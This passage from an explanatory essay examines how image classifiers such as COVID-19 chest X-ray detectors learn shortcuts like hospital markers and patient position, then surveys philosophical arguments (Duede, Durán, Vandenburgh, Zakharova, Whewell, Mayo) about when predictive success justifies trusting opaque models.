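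DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from it but 0.76 on the Spanish images, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. For networks trained on the Spanish images, AUC fell from 0.995 on Spanish images to 0.70 on the first dataset. Performance also dropped for simpler networks and for networks tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

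To find the cues, the researchers then made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, and trained other networks to redraw negative images as positive ones and vice versa. Both methods pointed partly to the lungs, where real signs of the disease appear, and partly to the left-right markers and the image edges. The maps also highlighted arrows and other annotations.

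DeGrave and colleagues got more direct evidence by editing images by hand. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to about one half. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image raised the estimate from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. Moving random patches of the same size seldom had as large an effect. These edits show that the network could respond to markers and shoulders, but they involved too few images to show how much of its score came from them.

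Testing a model at a new hospital will usually reveal a reliance on markers, because marker styles differ between hospitals. Reliance on shoulder position is harder to detect. In both datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, so a network that used this cue could keep part of its score when tested on the other dataset. Zech and colleagues raised a similar concern about portable X-rays, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department.

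Suppose every hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, which makes their shoulders appear higher in the picture. A rule based only on shoulder height would then work about equally well everywhere and pass validation at any number of outside hospitals. The transfer claim would be true even though the mechanism claim was false, as with the chest drains described earlier. The rule would fail on a patient with early COVID-19 who stood for the X-ray.

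DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that the networks lost half of their performance on the other dataset, and that shared cues explain some of what remained. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the shared cues contributed, and real signs of disease can also be harder to detect in images from another source.

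### Better data and newer training methods

There is stronger evidence that better data reduce the problem than that better network designs do. Janizek told Physics World that in the COVID-19 study, changing the architecture had a limited effect, while changing the data had a "very sizable impact". He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases, so that the source no longer reveals the diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) also warns that adding images doesn't necessarily help, but that less biased and more accurately labelled images can.

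*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* used networks built to detect particular shortcuts. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. Differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Finding no shortcut in a dataset applies only to the shortcuts that the networks were built to detect.

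It is less clear whether newer training methods have helped. Chest drains made much less difference to the AUC for collapsed lung for MedCLIP, in the 2026 study, than for the older network that reproduced CheXNet, so training on images and reports together may have reduced the reliance on drains. But the 2026 study's drain labels contain errors, which mix images with and without drains and can make the difference look smaller than it is.

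Other methods try to remove shortcuts during training, for example by forcing a network to ignore which source an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this can't work when all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, because a network that ignored the source would also have to ignore the diagnosis.

Invariant risk minimization instead uses data from several environments, such as hospitals, and looks for features for which the same final prediction rule works best in every environment. If colour matched the class 95% of the time in one hospital's pictures and 70% in another's, while shape matched it 85% of the time in both, the method would favour shape. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) argues that the method recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough. That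 condition is hard to meet for a cue like shoulder position. If shoulder position predicts the disease equally well at every training hospital, it meets the method's requirement just as a real sign of disease would.

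## Is a record of correct predictions enough if the mechanism is unknown?

A COVID-19 detector that relied on shoulder position could be right about most patients for years at many hospitals. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such a record would justify doctors in believing its next answer. They disagree both about what a record of success can prove and about how much proof a user needs.

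### What a test record leaves out

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but argues that a model's past success isn't enough to justify it. Duede uses the phrase "brute inductive considerations" for the simplest justification, that the model has been right before and so will probably be right again.

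The past success of deep learning is poor evidence that a particular model is reliable, since nobody knows how many failed models researchers have trained and discarded. Scientists therefore look at how that model performs on held-out data. Duede's first worry about this evidence is that real-world data often have fat tails, so unusual cases are far more common than under a bell curve. These cases are also so varied that a test set can contain only a small part of them.

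This is consistent with the held-out guarantee, which covers only the average error. Suppose 1% of a population consists of 1,000 kinds of rare case, all equally common. A test set of 10,000 items will contain about 100 rare cases, of about 95 different kinds. The score will reflect the model's errors on rare cases as a group, but the developers will have no results for the other 905 or so kinds.

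Underspecification makes this worse, because several models can have the same score and fail on different rare cases. Scientists normally choose between rival models by examining how each represents its target. Duede argues that opacity prevents them from doing this with deep networks, so they can't tell under what conditions a network will fail.

Opacity is only part of the problem, since D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification even in readable linear models. Stress tests can distinguish models with equal scores without anyone examining how they work, but only if the tests' designers thought of the right kind of failure. Duede is therefore right that a held-out score alone doesn't show where a model will fail.

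### Thermometers, simulations and experts

People rely on many things they don't understand. Scientists long used mercury thermometers because of observed correlations, and Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his day couldn't explain how they worked. Duede argues that networks still need special justification, because a physical process connects these instruments to the world. Once people know the limits within which a thermometer works, they can count on the mercury to expand the same way every time. A network has no such physical link, because its output is a mathematical function of its input.

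The model's function is as constant as the expansion of mercury, since the same pixels always produce the same output, but the relation between the pixels and the disease can change. A law of nature connects temperature with the volume of mercury, whereas the left-right markers in the COVID-19 images predicted the diagnosis only because of how people assembled the dataset.

Computer simulations are a closer comparison. A computer predicting the motion of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) performs far more steps than anyone could check, but scientists know the equations, the approximation method, and the conditions under which that method works. With a deep network, they know the arithmetic but not the principles that the learned weights implement.

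Duede also argues that our reasons for trusting experts don't justify trusting deep networks. A physicist may accept a theorem from a mathematician without being able to follow the proof. The mathematician's reputation and the journal's peer review are good reasons to believe that a sound proof exists, but only because somebody has the proof and can check it. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can assess them. Saliency maps don't solve this, because they estimate how the output would change if the input changed, and people have to guess the reasons from that. Duede concludes that relying on deep networks requires a new kind of justification, and considers experiments on the networks themselves a promising source of it.

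### Evidence from outside the model

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, agrees that a high score is not enough but argues that the remaining justification can come from outside the model. This view, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (2019), which applied the view to computer simulations, gives the example of a man who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because he has counted. Counting small numbers is usually reliable, so his belief is justified even without a theory of arithmetic.

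In Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. Reliability here is a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, so a good record is only evidence of it. Durán calls the various kinds of evidence "reliability indicators" and sorts them into three types:

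- technical performance, such as accuracy, validation against clinical data, and tests on out-of-distribution data
- scientific practice, such as the involvement of experts and agreement with established theory
- social assessment, such as debate among scientists and replication of results

No indicator is decisive, and their importance varies with the context. Durán's main example of a high score without the other indicators is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted or convicted. The network separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.95. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests the original result was not simply overfitting.

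Durán argues that this network can't justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurate it is. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories have no connection with research on crime. But under Durán's definition, a network that was right most of the time, across an appropriate range of people, would be reliable. The conclusion is easier to defend if the missing indicators are a reason to doubt that the accuracy would last. Without independent evidence that criminals' faces differ, the score more likely comes from a difference between the two collections of photographs.

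An earlier manuscript, Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, describes a more successful case, in which the company BenevolentAI used a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs to identify baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán then imagines a system that picks the same drug by data analysis alone, with no medical theory built in. Durán argues that researchers should not accept that answer at face value, but could become justified in accepting it by comparing it with what they know about the disease. On this view, an algorithm with no scientific theory in it can still contribute to a justified belief if people assess its output properly.

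For any form of reliabilism, it is hard to say which cases should count. Durán notes that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgments. Durán calls such programs locally reliable. But reliability can also vary between patients in the same hospital. The model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, for example, differed in reliability between patients with and without chest drains. A doctor treating a patient without a drain needs the model's score for such patients, but nobody would calculate that score unless they suspected that drains affect the model's reliability.

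The radiologist who spotted the problem didn't need to understand the model's weights, so the case supports Durán's view that evidence from outside the model can be enough. It also shows that much depends on finding the right evidence. Durán leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict.

### Right answers and luck

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, grants that a reliable model can justify a belief but argues that trusting the model requires knowledge, which is stronger than justification. Suppose someone reads 8:14 on a stopped clock when the time happens to be 8:14. Their belief about the time is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right. But they don't know the time, and they would have believed it was 8:14 even if they had looked a minute later.

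Many philosophers explain what is missing with a *safety condition*, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. The belief must be true in every similar situation in which the person would still hold it. A model's answer meets this condition if there is no similar case in which the model would give the same answer and be wrong. A detector that identifies COVID-19 partly by shoulder position can fail the condition even when its diagnosis is correct, because it might have given the same answer for a healthy patient in that position.

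Vandenburgh compares such a model to purely statistical evidence in court. In a well-known thought experiment, the only evidence about whose bus caused a crash is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming Blue Bus in such cases would be right most of the time, but it seems wrong to punish the company on that evidence alone or to stop investigating. Vandenburgh takes this to show that people need knowledge before they treat a question as settled and act on the answer.

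A reliabilist can reply that using an irrelevant feature matters only if it leads to errors in practice. Doctors also routinely act on probabilities, as when they start treatment before a diagnosis is certain. The bus example is persuasive partly because we apply special standards to punishment. Vandenburgh's demand is most plausible when the model's answer is final, as it would be if a hospital sent patients home without a doctor looking at their X-rays.

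The safety condition is also less strict than a demand for a perfect mechanism. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that must report x, which is either 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant input y, again 0 or 1. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 whenever z is greater than 0.5. If x is 0, z is 0, and if x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The model uses y in its calculation, but y can never make its answer wrong. Its answers are safe, although an accurate explanation of the calculation would mention an irrelevant feature.

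A model also doesn't have to withstand every possible disturbance. If altered images could fool a detector but nobody is likely to alter them, the detector can still provide knowledge. But that depends on where the detector is used. Suppose it can't tell SARS from COVID-19. In a hospital where SARS is common, even its correct COVID-19 diagnoses would be unsafe, because the same answer could easily have been wrong.

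The main weakness of this standard is that nobody has a general way to measure which cases are similar. Moving a patient a few centimetres barely changes the situation but can change a large share of the pixels. Researchers can still check particular cases without understanding the network's weights, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping markers and moving shoulders.

### What the predictions assume

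Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, makes the more general claim that no record of predictions can by itself justify trust in a model. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, and for any possible future result, some of those models predict it. Deep networks are a clear example because a large enough network can approximate almost any function. If someone added an invented result to the real data, some set of weights would fit both. The choice between models that fit the data must therefore rest on assumptions.

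Traditional science has the same problem. Physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before finding cases where the laws fail. Scorzato accepts this but argues that scientific theories have an advantage because they explain a wide range of phenomena with few assumptions, and evidence from other fields limits those assumptions. With a deep network, nobody knows which details of the starting weights, the data and the training affect the result, so all of them count as assumptions, far too many for anyone to review.

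Scorzato asks only that people understand the assumptions that determine a model's results. They don't have to follow every step of its calculations, which nobody could do for most modern scientific simulations either. Scorzato waives this requirement when someone checks the outputs independently. For example, if a network suggests possible drugs and a laboratory tests them, the tests establish which ones work and the network only speeds up the search.

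Scorzato's claim is too strong if it covers performance claims. The held-out guarantee also depends on the assumption that the test items are a random sample of the cases people care about. But people can examine this assumption without understanding the model, because it is about data collection. The argument has more force against transfer claims, because people can't tell from a score on one population whether another population is similar in the ways that matter.

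### From the model to the phenomenon

Some philosophers think predictive success also supports claims about a mechanism. According to the "no miracles" argument, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, argue that if this reasoning is sound, a version of it shows that successful AI systems probably represent important aspects of what they model accurately.

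Oh and Jin argue that predictive success can't establish how a phenomenon works, even when researchers also have a correct explanation of the model. Researchers test whether the model is reliable by comparing its outputs with the outcomes of the phenomenon. They test whether an explanation of the model, such as a saliency map, is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison examines the causes and mechanisms that produce the phenomenon's outcomes, so claims about them need other support.

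Even perfect accuracy doesn't show that a model works the same way as the system it predicts. Suppose a clerk adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time. One program does the same, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both programs match the clerk's answer for every n, and a programmer could explain either one faithfully, but only the explanation of the first program also describes how the clerk works. A researcher who had only that program and inferred the clerk's method from it would be right by luck, because the same reasoning applied to the second program would lead to a false conclusion.

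One possible reply is to build known causes into the model, so that a faithful explanation of the model must also describe the phenomenon. Oh and Jin object that the researchers have then assumed the structure rather than discovered it. The constraint also works only at the level of detail at which the researchers impose it. A network forced to base its diagnosis on the lungs couldn't use the shoulders, but it might still process the lungs in a way unrelated to how the disease develops.

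The missing evidence has to come from knowledge of the phenomenon. For example, to find out whether a model that reads X-rays relies on signs of disease or on the patient's position, researchers could edit an image to show a sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones, or find a ward that X-rays everyone in the same position. Either test requires some knowledge of the disease or the hospital.

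The argument shows that accuracy and a faithful explanation don't prove a claim about mechanism. Success could still be evidence for such a claim, and the no-miracles argument doesn't need it to be proof. But the no-miracles argument assumes that a model with the wrong mechanism would be unlikely to succeed, and the pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors show that this assumption can be false when the only success is on a single benchmark.

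Oh and Jin concede that reliability is enough for prediction, and that people may be justified in believing an output is approximately right without having any idea why. Oh and Jin also accept that an explanation of a model can suggest hypotheses about the phenomenon, and that researchers can compare these hypotheses with existing theory and test them.

A record of correct predictions may not be enough when people use the predictions to decide what to do. Durán's manuscript describes a system that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk and rated those with asthma as low risk. The ratings were statistically accurate, but they reflected the different care that asthma patients received. A hospital that used the ratings to give these patients less care could remove the care that had kept their risk low.

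Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* compares two networks that were designed with similar methods and are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from healthy moles, and the other classifies people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Doctors already had good independent evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of melanoma, but any connection between facial shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. The first network can therefore contribute much more to understanding its subject.

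Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target "link uncertainty" and argues that reducing it often matters more than making the model transparent. The evidence needed also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. People have justified racism and eugenics with theories about reading character from faces, so Sullivan sets a higher standard for the second network. Even a well-supported link doesn't guarantee that a model will work on other groups of people, since the melanoma network is accurate only on white skin.

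### AlphaFold and the unknown principle of folding

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, brings these arguments together. It predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein folds from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. By 2024 it had predicted more than 200 million structures, while the main archive of structures, most of them determined by experiment, held about 170,000 in 2020. Nobody knows a general principle from which a protein's shape can be derived, and nobody can read one from AlphaFold's weights. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, assumes that the predictions are reliable and presents three plausible statements that can't all be true:

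1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, which means that no human knows it or has any way to access it.

In support of the first statement, Zakharova points out that scientists use AlphaFold's structures much as they use experimentally measured ones. Drug researchers, for example, test the molecules they design, but they usually don't test the predicted protein shapes those designs are based on.

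The second statement explains why a good record alone seems insufficient. Someone who knows that only one lottery ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that a particular ticket will lose. A "science guru" who kept predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries would not produce scientific knowledge by doing so. By contrast, scientists knew that black holes existed decades before they had direct evidence, because the well-confirmed theory of general relativity implied it.

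Zakharova keeps both of these statements and rejects the third. The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise, so something can be known to science even if no individual currently knows it. On Bird's account, such knowledge must be expressible as a proposition, come from a process that filters out falsehoods, and feed into further research or action. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold contains an implicit principle of folding that meets these conditions. If so, its predictions follow from something known to science, although no scientist knows it.

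A critic could instead weaken the second statement, so that a prediction also counts as knowledge if it comes from enough data through a process that filters out errors. Zakharova objects that this only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable and leaves its underlying principle outside scientific knowledge. But Zakharova's own solution depends on the same kind of filtering. If peer review and continual correction can make an unreadable principle part of scientific knowledge, it is hard to see why they can't do the same for the predictions themselves.

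The solution also assumes that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding. Zakharova acknowledges that the system might use shortcuts that don't reflect how proteins fold in nature, but leaves that question for a separate investigation. Oh and Jin's argument shows why the assumption matters. Many different computations could produce accurate structures, so AlphaFold's accuracy doesn't establish that it has found nature's principle. Without the assumption, its predictions may be just as useful, but they no longer satisfy the second statement as Zakharova interprets it.

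Zakharova also argues that computational reliabilism can't explain how AlphaFold produces knowledge, because nobody can validate a prediction about a protein whose structure nobody has measured. But Durán's indicators apply to the algorithm rather than to each output. Researchers can test AlphaFold on proteins whose structures they know, and Zakharova's assumption that AlphaFold is reliable needs that kind of evidence.

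Scorzato lists protein folding among the uses in which people check the results by other means, whereas Zakharova says people mostly don't check the structures. Both can be right, because a laboratory test of a drug checks the protein structure indirectly. If the drug binds to the protein as predicted, the relevant part of the structure was probably good enough. But the test provides little evidence about the rest of the protein, and none about the many structures that nobody has used in an experiment.

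### Which claim is in dispute

Duede, Durán, Vandenburgh and Scorzato give little reason to doubt a performance claim based on a large random sample, although Scorzato insists that it too depends on assumptions. They disagree mainly about transfer claims. Duede denies that a held-out score alone can support a transfer claim, and Scorzato denies that any record of predictions alone can. Durán agrees with Duede about scores but thinks other outside evidence can provide the missing support. Vandenburgh asks for a particular kind of transfer, to similar cases that might have occurred but didn't.

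Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel defend the mechanism claim, while Oh and Jin dispute it. Sullivan also disputes it where independent evidence is missing. Zakharova assumes that AlphaFold's success transfers to new proteins, but she needs a mechanism claim to turn its predictions into scientific knowledge. Durán's view is compatible with Oh and Jin's, because a model may deserve belief as a predictor even if its success leaves the mechanism unknown. Durán does disagree with Scorzato about whether any amount of outside evidence can support a transfer claim for a model whose assumptions nobody can review.

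## Why should success on a different kind of task count for more?

Durán holds, and Scorzato denies, that outside evidence can support a transfer claim about an opaque model. If Durán is right, some of that evidence should count for more than the rest. The Cambridge polymath William Whewell (1794–1866) ranked evidence for scientific theories in a similar way. He thought a theory gained more support from explaining facts of a new kind than from predicting more facts of the kind its author had already used.

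### Whewell's ranking

In *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, Coko (2023) sets out Whewell's tests of a hypothesis from weakest to strongest. The hypothesis must at least agree with the facts it was meant to explain. A stronger test is whether it also predicts new facts of the same kind. The strongest is whether it accounts, without adjustment, for facts of a different kind from those its author had in mind. Whewell called success on this last test consilience, a "jumping together" of separate lines of reasoning.

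Whewell compared a hypothesis to the key of a coded message. If a key makes sense of the visible part of a message and also works on the rest once it is uncovered, that is a successful prediction. Consilience is more like two people independently arriving at the same key from two different messages.

Whewell's main example was Newton's theory of gravitation. The idea that the Sun's attraction weakens with the square of the distance explained Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. It also explained Kepler's first two laws, which describe the shape of a planet's orbit and how its speed changes along the way, although nobody had seen a connection between these laws before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* (2000) gives a second case. Newton inferred universal gravitation from how the Sun, Moon and planets disturb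 one another's motion, and it turned out to explain the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis.

In machine learning, testing a model on data from its training distribution corresponds to Whewell's prediction of facts of the same kind. For consilience, the model would have to succeed on a task that differs from its training task in a way the developers had not prepared for.

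Castellani (2024), in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, argues that consilience depends on surprise and that a few lines of evidence can be enough. She contrasts it with robustness, where scientists deliberately look for agreement between many methods. Her example is the physicist Jean Perrin, who used thirteen procedures to find Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. By her standard, a leaderboard with fifty tasks offers little consilience if developers have tuned their models to all fifty.

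### Why consilience is not proof

Whewell believed that consilience guaranteed truth. "No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence", he wrote, and he claimed that no false theory in the history of science had achieved it.

John Stuart Mill, his main critic, replied that what people find inconceivable depends on their habits of mind. Mill also used the example of the coded message against him. Someone could compose an inscription with a double meaning, so that a wrong reading that fitted the visible letters would also fit the hidden ones. Mill thought it made no difference whether the additional facts were of the same kind or a new one, because another hypothesis might explain them equally well.

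The history of science also doesn't establish Whewell's claim. Coko points out that no number of past examples could show that a false theory can never achieve consilience, and that Whewell's best examples, Newton's gravitation and the wave theory of light, are not strictly true. Whewell was probably confident because he believed that God had made the world according to certain ideas and had put the same ideas in human minds. Without that belief, nothing rules out a false hypothesis that fits several kinds of fact.

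These objections show that consilience can't guarantee truth, but it can be strong evidence. Newton's theory still predicts tides and most planetary motion very accurately. Its consilience was therefore an excellent sign that it would work in new cases, over a wide but limited range, and a weaker sign that it correctly described what gravity is. The same is probably true of a learned model, so success on a new kind of task should support a transfer claim more strongly than a mechanism claim.

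Mill's objection also implies that a new test of any kind adds no evidence if a wrong hypothesis would pass it just as easily.

### Overfitting, and what held-out data can't prevent

One modern explanation of why prediction impresses us is that it guards against overfitting, which happens when a model fits the accidents of a particular sample. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Hitchcock and Sober compare predicting an observation with accommodating it, which means using it to formulate the theory. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. On this view, a prediction is valuable because a theory can't have overfitted an observation that wasn't used to formulate it.

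Held-out data protect machine learning against fitting accidents of the sample in the same way, but not against artefacts that also appear in the held-out data. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, hospital and diagnosis were linked in the held-out images too, so a model could avoid overfitting completely and still depend on that link.

Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, proposed a test to address this gap. They wanted a way to compare mathematical models of human behaviour that would favour sound principles over mere flexibility. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers fit a model to one part of a sample and score it on another part from the same experimental design. As the sample grows, the two parts converge on the same population values, so the model that fits the first part best will almost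 certainly fit the second part best too. They conclude that cross-validation adds almost nothing when the sample is large.

Neural networks can memorize a large training set, so a first held-out test remains essential, but a second adds much less evidence. If the first test contains 10,000 items, another 10,000 from the same population would only narrow the margin of error from 1.4 to 1.0 percentage points.

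Under the *generalization criterion*, researchers instead fit each model in one experimental design and score it in a new one:

1. Divide the experimental conditions into a calibration design and a generalization design.
2. Fit each model's parameters to the calibration data.
3. Check that these data determine the parameters precisely.
4. Keep the parameters fixed, calculate each model's predictions for the new design, and check that the models disagree there.
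5. Measure each model's error in the new design.
6. Choose the model with the smallest error.

In Busemeyer and Wang's first example, imaginary consumers decide whether to buy a product, and the share who buy rises with the product's usefulness along an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted three models to the lowest 350 of 500 levels of usefulness and tested them on the highest 150. The models were a slightly wrong S-shaped curve, a straight line, and a cubic polynomial, which can bend in ways that make no sense for this problem. The table shows how much worse each model did than the true curve, so lower numbers are better.

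| Model | Lowest 350 levels | Highest 150 levels |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve | 1.61 | 3.64 |
| Cubic polynomial | 0.21 | 9.56 |
| Straight line | 15.85 | Undefined |

The polynomial won on the levels used for fitting but lost on the new levels, because its curve did not keep rising with usefulness. The straight line predicted probabilities above 1, so its error was undefined. Busemeyer and Wang used exact population values here, so sampling noise did not affect the result, and a larger test from the same distribution could not have changed the polynomial's lead.

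Their second example used simulated choices between gambles. They fitted the models to 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs and tested them on 12 conditions with large ones. A model with six adjustable parameters beat a model with two on the small and medium payoffs, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. On the large payoffs, the six-parameter model's error was more than 270 times that of the simpler model. The simpler model was wrong about how people value money, but unlike the other model, it included the principle that people choose less consistently between two options when the difference in their outcomes is more variable.

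Busemeyer and Wang built these examples to illustrate the method, and in each case they gave one model much of the structure of the process that generated the data. The examples therefore prove that a new design can reverse a ranking, but not that it usually does. The criterion assumes that a good model's parameters stay the same in the new conditions.

In a variant closer to Whewell's idea, researchers estimate a model's parameters from one type of measurement and use them to predict another. In an earlier study, Busemeyer and James Townsend estimated parameters from which option people chose and then predicted how long they took to choose. Busemeyer and Wang warn that this method works only if the two measurements are not too highly correlated.

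### Severe tests

*Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) gives a condition that applies to both old and new kinds of test. Data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with them and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. A test that meets the second requirement is called severe.

How severe a test is depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a model gets 10% of 10,000 held-out items wrong, and someone claims that its expected error is below 15%. If the expected error were 15% or more, the chance of a result this good would be less than one in a billion billion, by Hoeffding's inequality, so the performance claim has passed a very severe test. Now suppose someone claims, from the same result, that the model sorts objects by shape. A model that used colour could have scored just as well or better, so the result hardly tests this claim about the model's mechanism.

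Mayo applies the distinction to statistics in general. A method that rarely leads to errors over many uses has good performance, which is necessary but not sufficient for severity. She notes that performance has become more important with AI and machine learning, but maintains that drawing a conclusion about a specific claim is a separate task.

This standard explains why Whewell's ranking is often right and when it will fail. A new kind of task tends to be a severe test of a claim about mechanism because most shortcuts stop working there. If a shortcut still works on the new task, the task's novelty does not make the test more severe.

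### A worked example

Probability theory can show how much a new kind of test might add. Suppose a model has done well on its benchmark, and there are two explanations. Under M, it tracks the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. Under A, it uses an artefact. Before any further test, the two are equally probable, so the odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, passing a test changes the odds as follows:

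new odds of M to A = old odds × P(pass | M) / P(pass | A)

If the next test comes from the same distribution, it still contains the artefact. Suppose the model would pass with probability 0.95 under either explanation. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.95 = 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds, and neither would a hundred more tests of this kind.

Suppose a new kind of test removes the artefact, so that the model would pass with probability 0.95 under M but 0.10 under A. A pass then multiplies the odds of M by 9.5, and its probability becomes 9.5/10.5, or about 0.90.

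| Tests passed | Odds of M to A | Probability of M |
|---|---|---|
| Another same-distribution test | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One new kind of test | 9.5 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Two independent new kinds | 90 to 1 | 0.99 |
| One new kind, then one that admits the same artefact | 9.5 to 1 | 0.90 |

Two tests are independent here if, once we know which explanation is true, passing one does not change the chance of passing the other. This condition is demanding because a model that relies on colour might pass the first new test by using the background instead, and the second test would then have to remove the background cue as well.

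Failure is informative too. The model would fail the new test with probability 0.05 under M and 0.90 under A, so a failure lowers the probability of M from 0.50 to about 0.05. But a sound model may also struggle with unfamiliar material, such as images from a new scanner, and the more likely it is to fail, the less a failure counts against M. If the chance of passing under M were only 0.50, a pass would still raise the probability of M to 0.83, while a failure would lower it only to 0.36.

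The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who initially gave M a probability of 0.10, perhaps because earlier models in the field had used shortcuts, would reach only 0.51 after one pass.

Treating M and A as the only possibilities creates a more serious difficulty. Mayo calls a similar mistake the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism. In one of her examples, someone compares the hypothesis that all swans are black with the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white. A single white swan refutes the first, so the second wins the comparison by an infinite margin. But the observation does almost nothing to rule out that 30% of swans are white.

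In the model's case, the overlooked possibility is a second artefact, B, that is also present in the new test. If M, A and B start out equally probable, and the model would pass with probability 0.95 if it relied on B, a pass nearly eliminates A but leaves M and B at 0.475 each. Shoulder position was such an artefact for the COVID-19 detectors.

Mayo also warns about selective reporting. Suppose a developer runs twenty independent new tests and announces one pass without mentioning the other results. A model that uses the artefact has a 10% chance of passing each test, so it has an 88% chance of passing at least one. Learning only that the model passed at least one test raises the probability of M from 0.50 to about 0.53. To get the full benefit of the calculation, researchers have to choose the test beforehand or report every test they ran.

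### When varied evidence confirms less

The worked example suggests a general rule that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) that the rule has exceptions.

They imagined that scientists test a hypothesis with an instrument they don't fully trust. With probability r the instrument is reliable and always gives the right answer. Otherwise it ignores the facts and gives a positive result at random, with probability a. After one positive result, the scientists can repeat the measurement with the same instrument or use a second, independent one. Bovens and Hartmann proved that a second positive result from the new instrument is better evidence only if

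2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1

Suppose r and a are both 0.2, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.50, and the measured effect occurs exactly when the hypothesis is true. One positive result raises that probability to 0.69. A second raises it to 0.88 if it comes from the same instrument, but only to 0.84 if from a new one.

The reason is that agreement between results is also evidence that the instrument is reliable. An instrument that guesses, and rarely guesses "yes", is unlikely to give two positive results. In this example, the first positive result raises the probability that the instrument is reliable from 0.20 to 0.38, and the second raises it to 0.76. Sometimes this increase outweighs the benefit of using independent instruments.

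However, a model that uses an artefact as a shortcut will pass every test that contains the artefact, unlike a model that guesses at random. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (Claveau, 2013) makes a similar criticism of the original calculation and treats an unreliable source as one with a constant bias. An instrument that is stuck on "yes" gives the same answer every time, so repeating the test provides no further evidence.

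| Source of two positive results | Unreliable instruments guess | Unreliable instruments are biased |
|---|---|---|
| The same instrument twice | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Two independent instruments | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In Claveau's version, two fully independent sources always provide stronger evidence than a single source. This comparison suits benchmarks better because the main worry with them is a repeated error.

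In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier then separated the independence of the sources from the variety of the things tested, which they called testable aspects of the hypothesis. They found that checking a second aspect was sometimes worse than checking the first one again, even with biased sources.

In one of their examples, a single source is reliable with probability 0.75. The hypothesis has several possible consequences, each with probability 1/3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report on the same consequence leaves it at 0.79, but a second positive report on a different consequence lowers it to 0.67.

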